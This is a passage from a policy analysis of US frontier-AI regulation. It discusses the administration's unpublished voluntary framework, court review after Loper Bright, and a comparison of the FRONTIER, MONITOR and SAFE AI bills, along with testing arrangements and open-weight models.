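So much of the voluntary framework is secret that it is hard to say much more in its favor. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Developers can't design models to meet requirements they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether the requirements make sense. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions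 in particular companies, without clear rules, that has left the industry very uncertain. By contrast, the NRC publishes its regulations and lets opponents challenge a proposed license before a panel of judges.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether companies are getting equal treatment. Anthropic lost two products that customers were already using, while OpenAI negotiated a limited launch. Perhaps Anthropic's models were more dangerous, or perhaps officials had learned from two messy weeks. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one writer suspects that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over the company's limits on military use of Claude. That is a guess about motive, but published criteria would have made it much easier to rule out.

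The James Madison Institute argues that if a company needs government approval to earn revenue, officials can ask for concessions in return. The first requests might serve the public, but later ones could concern what a model is allowed to tell people about politics. Any licensing agency has some of this power, but the NRC has less because its criteria are public and a rejected applicant can appeal.

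Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, so the dispute is mostly about who decides, on what published grounds, and with what right of appeal.

### What the courts would review

A court can review a decision only if somebody challenges it. A company that agrees to delay a release because an official asked has no order to appeal, and it may need the same official's goodwill for its next model. According to Just Security, courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a statute, but that may be true only of formal requirements.

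Formal export-control orders are also hard to challenge because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to sue agencies for acting arbitrarily. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers, but those cases are harder to win, especially within nineteen days.

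If Congress did pass a licensing law, courts could still reject the regulator's interpretation of it. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to work out the best reading for themselves. An agency that applied an old definition to a new kind of model would therefore need the court to agree that its reading was the best one, not just a reasonable one.

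Under the decision, Congress can still expressly give an agency the job of defining a term, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable" that leaves the agency some discretion. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given sensible reasons. The Atomic Energy Act already lets the Commission decide by rule what counts as a "utilization facility". An AI statute could similarly define a frontier model as one that the regulator determines by rule to be capable of specified harms. If Congress neither defined "frontier model" nor expressly left the definition to the agency, a judge would probably end up defining it.

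### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals under consideration in early December. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, seven weeks after circulating a longer draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee. That version relies heavily on disclosure. Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell an Under Secretary of Commerce about critical safety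 incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says the government could suspend a model's development or deployment, and the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties, because Maloy is a Republican.

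| Bill | Who sets the safety requirements | Who tests | What a release requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mostly developers; there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | No general approval, though the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, through its power to approve or refuse | Independent verification organizations | Government approval |
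| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government, through binding standards | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Meeting the standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

MONITOR is the bill closest to nuclear licensing, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The definition of a covered model also matters most in this bill, because a model that meets it can't be released without permission. The July version of FRONTIER, by Trahan and Obernolte, varied its requirements by company size. All frontier developers had to publish reports, but some duties applied only to "large" companies, and the verification requirement was aimed at "very large" ones. A company wrongly placed in one of these categories would have extra paperwork but could still release its model.

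The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to stop a model would apply to "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. "Immediate" could cause the same problem as "imminent" in Anthropic's draft, because it may not cover a weapon that takes a year to build. The Commerce Secretary's ordinary power to block a release is broader, which should help once it takes effect.

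Under the same draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would forbid fully automated AI research. But officials can't limit a rate of growth without measuring capability on a scale that companies can't easily game, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't agree on one.

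The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the duties would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, they would begin around the start of 2029. By then, at the rates of progress estimated earlier, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.8. Some delay is reasonable, because a regulator has to hire people before it can inspect anything, and 18 months is quick compared with Part 53. It may be best to start the simplest duties, such as incident reports, immediately.

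(None of the three is likely to pass in its present form. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.)

### Who should do the testing

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Evaluators can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. A licensed industry would attract money and talented people to the problem, whereas the best independent groups now depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

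This is a fair argument for funding the research, but it raises a problem for a bill like MONITOR. If nobody knows when a model has been tested enough, an official who has to approve or refuse it will have to use judgement, even with a verifier's report. The verifiers also need to be independent of the companies they check. Federal licensing helps because the government can revoke a lenient verifier's license. Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, so it lacked this protection.

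The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. It adds that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. Capacity is also the main practical doubt about the SAFE AI Act, which would need skilled evaluators, hired on government pay, inside every covered company.

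The FRONTIER Act has also had funding problems. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the July bill for giving nearly all its responsibilities to a new Under Secretary without a section setting up the office. The earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. Industry, by contrast, has resisted the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

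### Open weights

All three bills depend heavily on stopping a model, which works badly once its weights are public. An emergency order would reach the developer and the cloud companies that host the model, but not the people who have already downloaded it.

Requiring approval before release would avoid this problem, but it would burden open developers most. A company that sells access to a closed model can launch it to 50 customers, show the regulator the results and ask to expand. Weights can't be published in stages, so a cautious official would have strong reason to refuse approval. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could discourage open developers just as much. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might include actions taken by a copy that a stranger had altered. Exempting altered copies would solve that but would give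 any developer an obvious defense, since nearly every widely used open model has altered copies.

Developers might also argue that a ban on publishing weights violates the First Amendment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that encryption source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them as they read code. No higher court has settled the question.

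An American license wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights. RANE warns that federal limits on American models could help Chinese rivals. Congress could bar American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved foreign model. That would keep the model out of most commercial products, but someone with a few good chips and a copy of the weights could still run it.
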